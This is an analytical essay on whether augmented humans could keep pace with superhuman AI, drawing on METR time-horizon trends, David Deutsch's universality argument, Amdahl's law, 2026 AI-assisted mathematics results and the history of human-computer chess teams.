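# Could augmented humans keep pace with superhuman AI?

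## The argument and what "keeping pace" means

Augmentation is anything that increases what a person can do mentally. It can work from outside the body, like a notebook or search engine, or change the brain, like a drug or implant. Interest in it has grown with the prospect of superhuman AI, a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who cannot match such a system may lose income, influence and perhaps their say in what happens next.

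The augmentation argument is one reply to the worry that superhuman AI will outpace people. It holds that machine minds owe their advantages to memory and computing power, which people build and can therefore add to themselves, so machines gain no lasting advantage. The physicist David Deutsch defends the argument on philosophical grounds, and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk use a version of it when they propose merging with AI.

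### Possibility, pace and mootness

The argument can carry three different claims, and some of the disagreement about it comes from people defending one while their critics attack another.

*Possibility* is the claim that augmented people could have the same range as any machine, where range is everything a mind could think, learn or explain given enough time and memory. *Pace* is the claim that people could gain ability as fast as machines do. It concerns rate, or how much mental work a mind completes per hour or per dollar. *Mootness* is the claim that the difference between human and machine would stop mattering, either because the two had blended or because nothing people care about would depend on which was ahead.

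Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research and development, accept that augmented humans could in principle match superhuman AI, but they don't think augmentation would advance fast enough to keep pace. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to building a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. Somebody could in principle build one, but an inventor who started up to twenty years before the first mass-market car would still not have had it ready when the car arrived. The analogy shows that an enhancement can be possible and still come too late. It does not show how far human augmentation would lag behind AI, which depends on actual rates of improvement.

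Augmented people could also keep pace with machines even if some ideas lie beyond any human brain, however much hardware surrounds it. They would only have to improve as quickly as machines on the work that both can do, such as law or chemistry. Keeping pace would not make superhuman AI moot, either. If machines already do a hundred times as much work per dollar as people, and both figures double every year, the ratio stays at a hundred, and employers still have a strong reason to choose machines.

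The claim that keeping pace is moot doesn't depend on either of the other two claims. A pocket calculator will always be better than its owner at long division, but the owner doesn't mind because it only works on the sums the owner enters. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to be as dependable can accept that humans will permanently lag behind it. But this assumes that AI will stay under human control, and evidence about drugs or implants can't settle whether it will.

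### Tools outside the head, changes inside it

The calculator is also the stock example for a distinction within augmentation. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish mere tools from enhancements in the full sense, which alter how a person's body or mind functions. A calculator helps its user reach the right product by doing the multiplication, without improving the user's own mathematical ability. Their wider term, "intellectual augmentation", covers both tools and enhancements, as "augmentation" does in the definition above.

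The line is open to dispute. The extended mind thesis holds that a device someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind, so the calculator's arithmetic might count as the owner's own. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both, can fall on either side of the line depending on their use. One might stimulate the brain to sharpen attention, while another just alerts its wearer when attention drifts. Erler and Müller count both as augmentation of attention, but only the first acts on the brain.

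Using AI as a tool is the easiest form of augmentation for keeping pace with AI, but it is also the form in which it is least clear that the person is keeping pace. The tool gets better each time the AI system improves, so the person and the tool together can advance about as fast as AI does. All of the improvement is in the tool, however, and the person contributes a shrinking share of the result. With a change to the brain, the new ability plainly belongs to the person, but brains are much harder to upgrade than software.

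### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

Proposals to amplify intelligence with machines are about as old as AI research. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) predicted a very close coupling of people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

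The obstacle at the time was delay. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* describes a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer's help. The commander formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to find the answer. Nearly all the delay came from communication between person and machine, so a faster processor would have saved almost none of it. Licklider also expected machine thinking to eventually outgrow human direction and end the partnership, so he was not making a claim about pace.

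The engineer Douglas Engelbart worked on the same connection at the Stanford Research Institute. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research programme for it, and *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defined the aim as a greater capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. Both quicker and better understanding counted towards that aim. Engelbart started from the premise that people affect the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it only through limited sensory ones. He therefore looked for ways to improve how people already reach their present level of effectiveness, with modern technology as a direct aid.

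Neither of them was trying to produce superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He listed four routes to it: a computer that is itself superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users, an interface so intimate that its users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. All but the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware.

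Vinge called the routes that run through people "Intelligence Amplification" and thought they might well be easier than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and that building on a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. So far, the opposite has happened. Engineers have trained capable machines without first finding out what a mind is, while the human brain remains very hard to extend.

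### How fast the machines are moving

Judging pace requires a measure of how quickly machines improve. The most widely used comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

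In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and METR put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

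Against a rival that grows like this, a one-off gain buys a fixed amount of time. Suppose that augmentation multiplies human ability by a factor *g*, once, and that the rival's ability doubles every *T* months. The rival needs log₂(*g*) doublings to make up a factor of *g*, and each doubling takes *T*, so:

time bought = *T* × log₂(*g*)

A treatment that makes skilled people ten times faster at every task in METR's set would cut a 27-hour task to 2.7 hours. Measured in augmented people's working hours, the machines' horizon would also fall from 27 hours to 2.7. Returning to 27 would take log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which is 12 months at 3.6 months each. This delay doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the treatment would gain people the same 12 months whether machines are well behind them when it arrives or already ahead.

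| One-off gain | Rival doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months | 80 months |

The time gained grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. A hundredfold improvement, far beyond anything a drug or a school has ever produced, gives people only twice as much time as a tenfold one. Delay also reduces the benefit, since a tenfold gain that arrives a year from now only restores today's ratio between people and machines.

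To keep pace, people would therefore need a new tenfold gain every year, each on top of the last. Even if augmentation doubled human ability every 12 months, which would be astonishing, the ratio of machine to human ability would still double about every five months.

### What the yardstick can bear

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a system can manage, based on how long the task takes humans. It does not measure intelligence or how long a system can run unattended. METR notes that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Performance is uneven even within the test set. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

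The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the measure, points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes are penalized in only a few. METR's November update added some work that calls for judgment, and the models did badly on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

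Phrases like "ten times as able" have a deeper problem. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an even scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Test scores can show that one system is better than another without showing how many times better. The formula above avoids this problem only because its *g* is a ratio of working times on a stated set of tasks, and its result would be meaningless if *g* were in IQ points.

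The formula depends only on the doubling time, which is the more robust part of METR's result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error in those times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

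Real work may not follow the same doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are around nine minutes long within Google and 16 minutes within OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

AI looks stronger if a lower success rate is acceptable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March the company's agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At these low success rates, the length of task they could manage at least doubled in seven months. If it doubles every seven months, a tenfold human gain would give people nearly two years instead of one, and could give them much longer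 if they insist on high reliability.

None of these doubling times will hold for decades. METR's estimated doubling time has roughly halved in under two years, and it could fall further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI now helps with the research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Growth could also slow. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubled speed as evidence against the strongest claims that scarce computing power holds research back, but thinks such a bottleneck could still slow research later.

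The trend cannot be extrapolated far in any case. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for ten years, it would grow about ten-billion-fold, from 27 hours to some 150 million years of full-time work. No human team could attempt a task that long to provide the comparison, and it is hard to say what such a task would be. The 3.6-month figure is a reasonable guide to the machines that augmented people would meet if the augmentation could arrive within a year or two, but not if it needs a generation.

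## David Deutsch's case that any machine advantage can be given to people

The philosophical version of the augmentation argument sets no date, so doubling times don't affect it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, describes humans as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. His clearest short statement of the case came in a 2022 interview, *David Deutsch*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people.

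Deutsch's answer concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can do every type of thinking humans can. In his view, that includes doing science, making art and falling in love. A superhuman AI need not be an AGI in this sense, since it could lack one of these abilities.

### The argument in six steps

1. A human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
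2. The brain's hardware therefore limits its owner in only two ways, through its speed and its memory capacity.
3. People can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to make their own thinking just as fast.
4. A special-purpose part of the brain, for love or mathematical insight, say, is also a computer. It exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals could do the same job.
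5. No concepts exist that other minds can grasp and people inherently cannot.
6. People and AGIs therefore have the same range.

The first four steps are about hardware and the fifth is about software, meaning the ideas and ways of thinking that a brain runs. Only the third step is about keeping pace, and it has the least support.

### A universal computer with a small memory

The first and most secure step in Deutsch's case is that a brain has the same computing power as a universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and anyone who can do mental arithmetic can follow such rules. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that a brain therefore has at least the machine's power, and that it can't have more because no model of computation is more powerful.

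However, a brain has finite memory, unlike a Turing machine, and Deutsch accepts this. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that his own computer falls short of universality only because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. Neither limit affects what he uses it for. People usually get around the brain's limited memory by storing information outside it, and Deutsch likes to quote a remark attributed to Einstein, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

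Paper lets a person store more, but not hold more in mind at once. Many psychologists put that limit at around four separate items. Some kinds of understanding seem to require holding the parts in mind together. For example, a student can check every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Deutsch could reply that working memory is memory too, and that people can add more of it. He may be right, but the history of pencil and paper is not evidence that they can, and nobody has yet wired extra working memory into a brain.

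The other hardware limit is speed, where the gap is enormous in practice. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations in a second. A person doing them by hand, at one per second, would need about 32 million years. Pinker made a similar point in the dialogue when Deutsch observed that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Pinker replied that it would be a poor choice for playing video games.

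The washing machine also shows that universality alone can't establish the conclusion, because it is too common. Deutsch told Sana's hosts that a brain, a chess engine and a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, are all alike as hardware but differ in the programs they run. A washing machine's chip could in principle run any program, but it understands nothing. In a related case from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Being able to carry out any computation is therefore different from being able to understand any explanation, so the claim that people are universal explainers has to rest on the program the human brain runs.

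### Rees and the limits of comprehension

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can provide more. If we lack something that no amount of hardware could provide, he argues, then Rees is supposing that only superior beings can understand part of the world. Deutsch regards this as a belief in the supernatural, no better than the belief that humans can't reach the top of Mount Olympus because gods live there.

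The second half of the dilemma is too quick. A natural truth could be open to some other kind of mind and closed to ours, just as quantum theory is natural but closed to chimpanzees. Deutsch has to reply that chimpanzees entirely lack the ability to create explanations, that people have it, and that it does not come in degrees. He is less cautious about this in the interviews than in the book, where he allows that intermediate levels of universality are conceivable and only tentatively assumes that there are none.

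Patel asked what could show that some problems are insoluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could settle this, because the theory is philosophical, but that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. "Perhaps our brains are too small" explains nothing, and people could say it about any unsolved problem. He contrasted it with undecidability in mathematics, where a proof shows exactly why no general method can answer certain questions. He argued that people can still understand something even when such limits apply. If the laws of physics contained an uncomputable function, physicists would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still write the function down and study its properties.

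This is a fair demand to make of Rees, who offers an analogy but no mechanism. The lack of a good argument for a limit doesn't prove that there is none, but it is some reason to doubt that one exists. People have also explained a great deal that their ancestors had no need to know, such as the age of the universe and the structure of the atom. The claim about range is plausible but so far unproven.

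### Changing the program

Even if every human brain could run the right program, people would still have to acquire it. Patel pressed this point with a survey of adult literacy in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem affecting so many people must lie in their software. He compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through the process of learning it.

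Patel then cited identical twins adopted by different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly the correlation between two tests of the same person. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some trait, unknown to researchers, that leads adults to treat them alike. Patel's explanation, that some of the difference between people lies in the brain's hardware, is simpler. But the dispute matters less to whether people can keep pace with AI than it seems to, because a limit that takes ten years of reluctant study to remove holds people back for those ten years whether or not it lies in the brain's hardware.

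Computers are easy to reprogram because someone can erase the memory and load new software, but nobody can do this with a brain. A person's knowledge depends on the strengths of roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons. Nobody can copy a skill from one person's connections to another's, so each person has to learn it.

One of Deutsch's own examples shows that an equal range doesn't ensure that people would keep pace. He told Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind by making intricate changes to the ape's neurons. On this view, apes have always had brains capable of quantum theory, but this has made no difference to them because they can't make the changes and nobody else knows how. People could likewise fall far behind a machine even if their brains could run the same programs.

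Deutsch thinks the ape experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. By that description, a new person using the ape's brain would come to understand quantum theory, rather than the ape itself. The same objection applies to radical augmentation of people. If matching a machine means rewriting most of someone's brain, the resulting mind may not be the one whose universality the argument was meant to defend.

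Deutsch could reasonably answer by comparing augmentation to growing up. A five-year-old who can't follow calculus may grow into an adult who can, and nobody thinks the adult has replaced the child, because each change grew out of the child's own thinking. Augmentation that someone chooses, absorbs and builds on could preserve the person in the same way. But the comparison works best for slow changes, and keeping pace with AI would require very fast ones.

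### Having a fast computer and running on one

Deutsch's fourth step, about special-purpose parts, holds up fairly well. If a region of the brain influences the rest only through its signals, a device that sent the same signals at the same times could replace it without changing how the rest works. Building one would require knowing in detail what the region computes, and Deutsch concedes that we don't yet know enough about the brain. Pinker raised a different doubt, that a system might solve problems without feeling anything. Deutsch thinks this is confused because there is nothing in a head except computation. The claim about range doesn't depend on who is right.

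The third step is weaker. When Deutsch first stated it, Patel said he would dispute that people can expand a brain's speed and memory arbitrarily and easily, but he left the point for later. In the 2025 interview, Joel Hellermark, Sana's chief executive, suggested that an AGI could do decades of thinking in seconds. Deutsch answered that such an AGI would simply have a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer."

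But an AGI would run on its computer, so doubling the hardware's speed would halve the time each thought takes. A person with a laptop twice as fast gets some answers sooner but still thinks about them at the same speed. Deutsch therefore cannot infer from people's ability to use faster computers that their thinking would become faster.

A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks several billion times a second, around ten million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and many fibres in the brain are much slower. Light travels through an optical fibre at about 200 million metres per second, well over a million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals.

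These ratios show that a mind could run much faster than biology allows, but not that a machine mind would think ten million times faster. A brain has some 86 billion neurons working at once, and a chip could need a great many clock cycles to imitate a single firing. An implant can't easily give people the extra speed. Suppose surgeons replaced one region of a brain with a chip that did the same job a million times faster. The chip would still have to wait for inputs from neurons, and the neurons receiving its outputs could not respond any sooner. Thinking as a whole would speed up only if nearly every step did, which in practice would mean replacing the brain with software.

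### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering shows how much this waiting costs. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job brings diminishing returns, because the part that stays slow comes to take up nearly all the time. Suppose that a share *s* of some work has to pass through unaided human thought, and a machine does the rest *k* times faster than the person could. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes *s* for the human part and (1 − *s*)/*k* for the machine's part, so:

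speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Suppose a ten-hour job has *s* = 0.1, so that one hour of it needs the person's own thought. A machine a thousand times faster does the other nine hours of work in 32 seconds, so the job takes an hour and half a minute, and the speed-up is 9.9. A machine a million times faster would save only that half minute.

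| Share left to unaided thought | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Deutsch told Sana's hosts that LLMs let him write perhaps twice as fast as before. If so, his own unaided thinking takes at most half the time he used to spend writing. If it takes close to half, he is already writing almost as fast as he can with this division of work, and a better model will help him only if he lets it do more.

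People can lower *s* by handing over more. But to match a rival whose abilities grow tenfold each year, they would have to cut *s* to a tenth of its previous value every year. A person who starts with 10% of a 2,000-hour working year spends 200 hours on unaided thought. That would have to fall to 20 hours after one year, 2 hours after two, and 12 minutes after three.

Amdahl's law is compatible with Deutsch's claim about range, because it doesn't limit what a slow thinker can eventually understand. It limits how much tools can speed up a person's work, however good the tools become, because it assumes that unaided thought runs at a fixed speed. A technology that sped up thought itself would exceed that limit.

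Deutsch and Pinker agreed that runaway AI is implausible because knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. In the Sana interview, Deutsch gave the example of an astronomer who launches a satellite and needs three years to collect the data, a wait that faster hardware would not shorten.

Amdahl's law can accommodate the point. Let *e* be the share of the original work that consists of waiting for the world, and suppose that it takes equally long for everyone. A machine working alone then has a limit of 1/*e*, and a person with the same machine has a limit of 1/(*e* + *s*). The machine's advantage over the pair can't exceed the ratio of the two:

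greatest advantage = (*e* + *s*)/*e* = 1 + *s*/*e*

If half of the work is waiting and a tenth is human thought, the machine can work up to twice as fast and the pair up to about 1.7 times as fast, so the machine's lead never exceeds 20%. People might keep pace fairly well for a long time in such a field, perhaps drug trials. If waiting makes up only 1% of the work and human thought is still a tenth, the machine's limit is 100 times as fast and the pair's is about 9, an elevenfold lead. Where there is nothing to wait for, the lead has no upper bound. Deutsch gives the example of a pure mathematician, who will get ten times as much thinking done if he or she can think ten times as fast.

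### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

A gap in rate should therefore appear first in mathematics. Mathematics is also a good place to look for a gap in range, because AI systems have now settled problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, and mathematicians have tried to understand the results.

The easiest case to follow is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if a certain determinant calculated from such a map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He noted that it is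 extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. To verify a counterexample of this kind, a reader calculates one determinant and checks that two different inputs give the same output.

A result about algorithms took people more work to understand. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and after decades of attempts many researchers had adopted the working hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend the algorithm, and they wrote the central part of the paper for readers without a background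 in the field.

The idea turned out to be well within human range. Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, produces a third grid, and 3SUM reduces to a problem in which only some of that grid's entries matter. Claude's algorithm modifies a multiplication method from 1982 to skip any work that serves only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude succeeded with an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981.

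Nine days later Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a shorter route to a slightly weaker result. Their version starts from an identity that anyone who remembers school algebra can check. Choose any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, set *p*₃ = 0, and let *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ = 0. Then, adding up over *j* = 1, 2, 3:

Σ [(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂

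The right-hand side is a typical entry of the product grid. Calculating it directly takes two multiplications, while the left-hand side uses seven. But the *x*s and *y*s cancel out, so the algorithm's designer can choose them so that six of the seven products are each shared by many entries. Only the subtracted product is used for just one entry. When the algorithm is applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, the sharing saves more work than the extra products add.

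The third case is harder. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones only on problems with a special structure, at least when speed is measured by how often a computer consults its input. They tied this to the statement that if the values of a low-degree polynomial vary enough, at least one of its variables must have a large influence on them. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model that was not yet public, found a complete proof on its third day and later improved it twice. The key step is a new inequality that depends on an unusual way of pairing strings of zeros and ones.

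Aaronson, a co-author of the conjecture, reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he wrote that he does not fully understand the proof himself but considers it correct, partly because the company had it formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He is relying on a program and on colleagues who have followed the argument. Scientists have always relied on one another in this way, which suggests that claims about human range are better made about people collectively than about each person.

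These cases favour Deutsch on range. In all three, a machine reached a result that people had failed to reach, and some people could follow the reasoning afterwards without an implant or any other change to their brains. Rees's worry would look stronger if experts had studied one of these proofs for months without understanding it. However, the sample is biased in Deutsch's favour, because people had posed all three problems in terms people understand, and the proofs draw on earlier human work. The write-ups also favour results that readers can absorb. Alman and Vassilevska Williams generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude but left them out because they were significantly more complicated. A system that chose its own problems and had no reason to keep its proofs readable would be a harder test.

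They count against Deutsch on speed. The machine took three days to settle a conjecture that had been open for 18 years. Nobody worked on it full time for all those years, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. People may not have done the explaining unaided, either. Karingula and Lovett describe a large swarm of AI agents that explored alternative proof strategies, and they refined the text with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Their nine days therefore measure how fast two experts can work with a great deal of machine help.

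The swarm also illustrates an advantage that the six steps leave out, which is that software can be in many places at once. In 2025, Deutsch was asked whether a billion AGIs of his own ability would benefit humanity. He said that two might be an advantage. He argued that exact copies would compete for the same job, and that people are valuable because they differ. But identical agents that are given different approaches to a problem will explore more possibilities than one agent would, and each can report what it finds to the others. A person can add memory or buy a faster computer, but can't be temporarily copied a thousand times.

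Deutsch would not count any of these systems as an AGI. He told Sana's hosts that LLMs are going in a great direction, but almost the opposite of the one that leads to AGI. In July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of LLMs for the University of Oxford's programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*. His standard for general intelligence is that a mind chooses its own motivations. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. The proofs of 2026 don't meet that test, but they do show that a machine can outpace people at work as demanding as research mathematics without being a universal explainer. His argument that people and AGIs are equal therefore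 doesn't show that people can keep pace with machines of this kind.

Understanding a finished proof also takes time, and giving the prover more computing power doesn't reduce that time. Suppose a specialist needs ten working days to absorb a major result, and so can absorb about 25 a year. If machines produce 25 in the specialist's field this year and the number grows tenfold each year, the specialist can follow all of them this year, a tenth next year and a hundredth the year after. Deutsch could still be right that people are capable of understanding every one of those proofs, even though no human would have read most of them.

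## Teams of people and computers, from chess to medicine

Nearly all the augmentation people use today comes from tools outside the body, and AI models are the most capable of these tools. The tools can improve while their users stay the same, so whether people keep pace depends on how long a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons, because computers overtook the best players in the 1990s and every game has a clear result.

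### Chess with a computer partner

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He then proposed that people and computers play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls hoping the combination would produce better chess than anyone had ever played.

The first match in this format, which Kasparov named Advanced Chess, took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a quickplay match that spring, according to Hartston (1998) in *Chess*. He also won the blitz play-off after the draw, which The Independent describes as played without computers. Six games are too few to prove much, but the computers may have removed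 the part of Kasparov's advantage that came from calculation.

Freestyle chess soon loosened the rules by letting anyone enter with any mix of people and computers. Players called a team of both a centaur. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had won a big online event with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster 2.5–1.5, although he also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton, the stronger of the amateurs, was rated 1685. Without computers, a player rated 900 points below an opponent should score about one point in 180 games.

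Kasparov concluded that two weak players with machines and a better process had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse process. The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared different engines' evaluations of any promising line. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. In the decisive game they were still following Stephen's preparation at move 17, in an opening he had tried in hundreds of practice games. At move 23 they rejected the move nearly all their engines rated best, because another suited their plan, and they won the game.

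Calling the amateurs weak players is a little misleading, because they were weak at chess but expert at running chess engines, which ratings don't measure. One four-game final is also weak evidence. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* records that a team running Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine that the amateurs had outlasted in the first event, won the next one.

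Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, made a broader comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and almost as many by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked by average error. The teams may have found the best move more often without being any better at avoiding serious mistakes.

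### When the human part vanished

In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the partnership between people and chess computers was nearly over. He listed four jobs that people still did. They told the computer which lines to skip, made it search more deeply where engines disagreed, managed the clock, and set traps for opponents whose habits they knew. These jobs take time, and people had been no help for years in games that lasted a minute. Some players on a computer-chess forum thought that people no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game either, but still did at a day per move.

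The best direct comparison of human-computer teams with unattended engines comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants and about 90 minutes a game. Its director, Nickel (2014), reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of 29 rounds the teams led the engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 15. The teams had also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting the two colours equally gives 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points.

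Even this small lead depended on which opponents the teams faced. Two entrants ran a private engine called Cryptic on unusually powerful hardware, and in 30 games against the teams it scored exactly as many points as they did. The teams' lead came entirely from the other 66 games. A team still won the tournament, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

One game from the event shows how a person could still help. Erdogan Günes passed up a winning queen check because his engines rated it as no better than a draw. In later tests, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check on its own. After someone entered the check and the next few moves by hand, it took about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made them work. A person with the right hunch could save an engine most of its search time. But according to Nickel, people also made operating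 mistakes, misread evaluations and lost time.

By 2017 the teams had lost their lead over engines. An engine called Zor won a similar online event, and the best team came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by the pseudonymous participant Ozymandias, gives performance ratings after 20 rounds of 2600 for Zor, 2594 for another engine, and 2589 and 2588 for two teams. The 11-point gap between Zor and the best team means an expected score of 51.6% instead of 50%, a difference far too small to detect in 20 games that are mostly draws. Ozymandias also corrected for some blunders, mostly mouse slips, which favours the teams because an unattended engine doesn't use a mouse.

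In live chess, the human contribution became too small to measure between 2014 and 2017, 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The interval could be much shorter in fields where machines improve faster than chess engines did.

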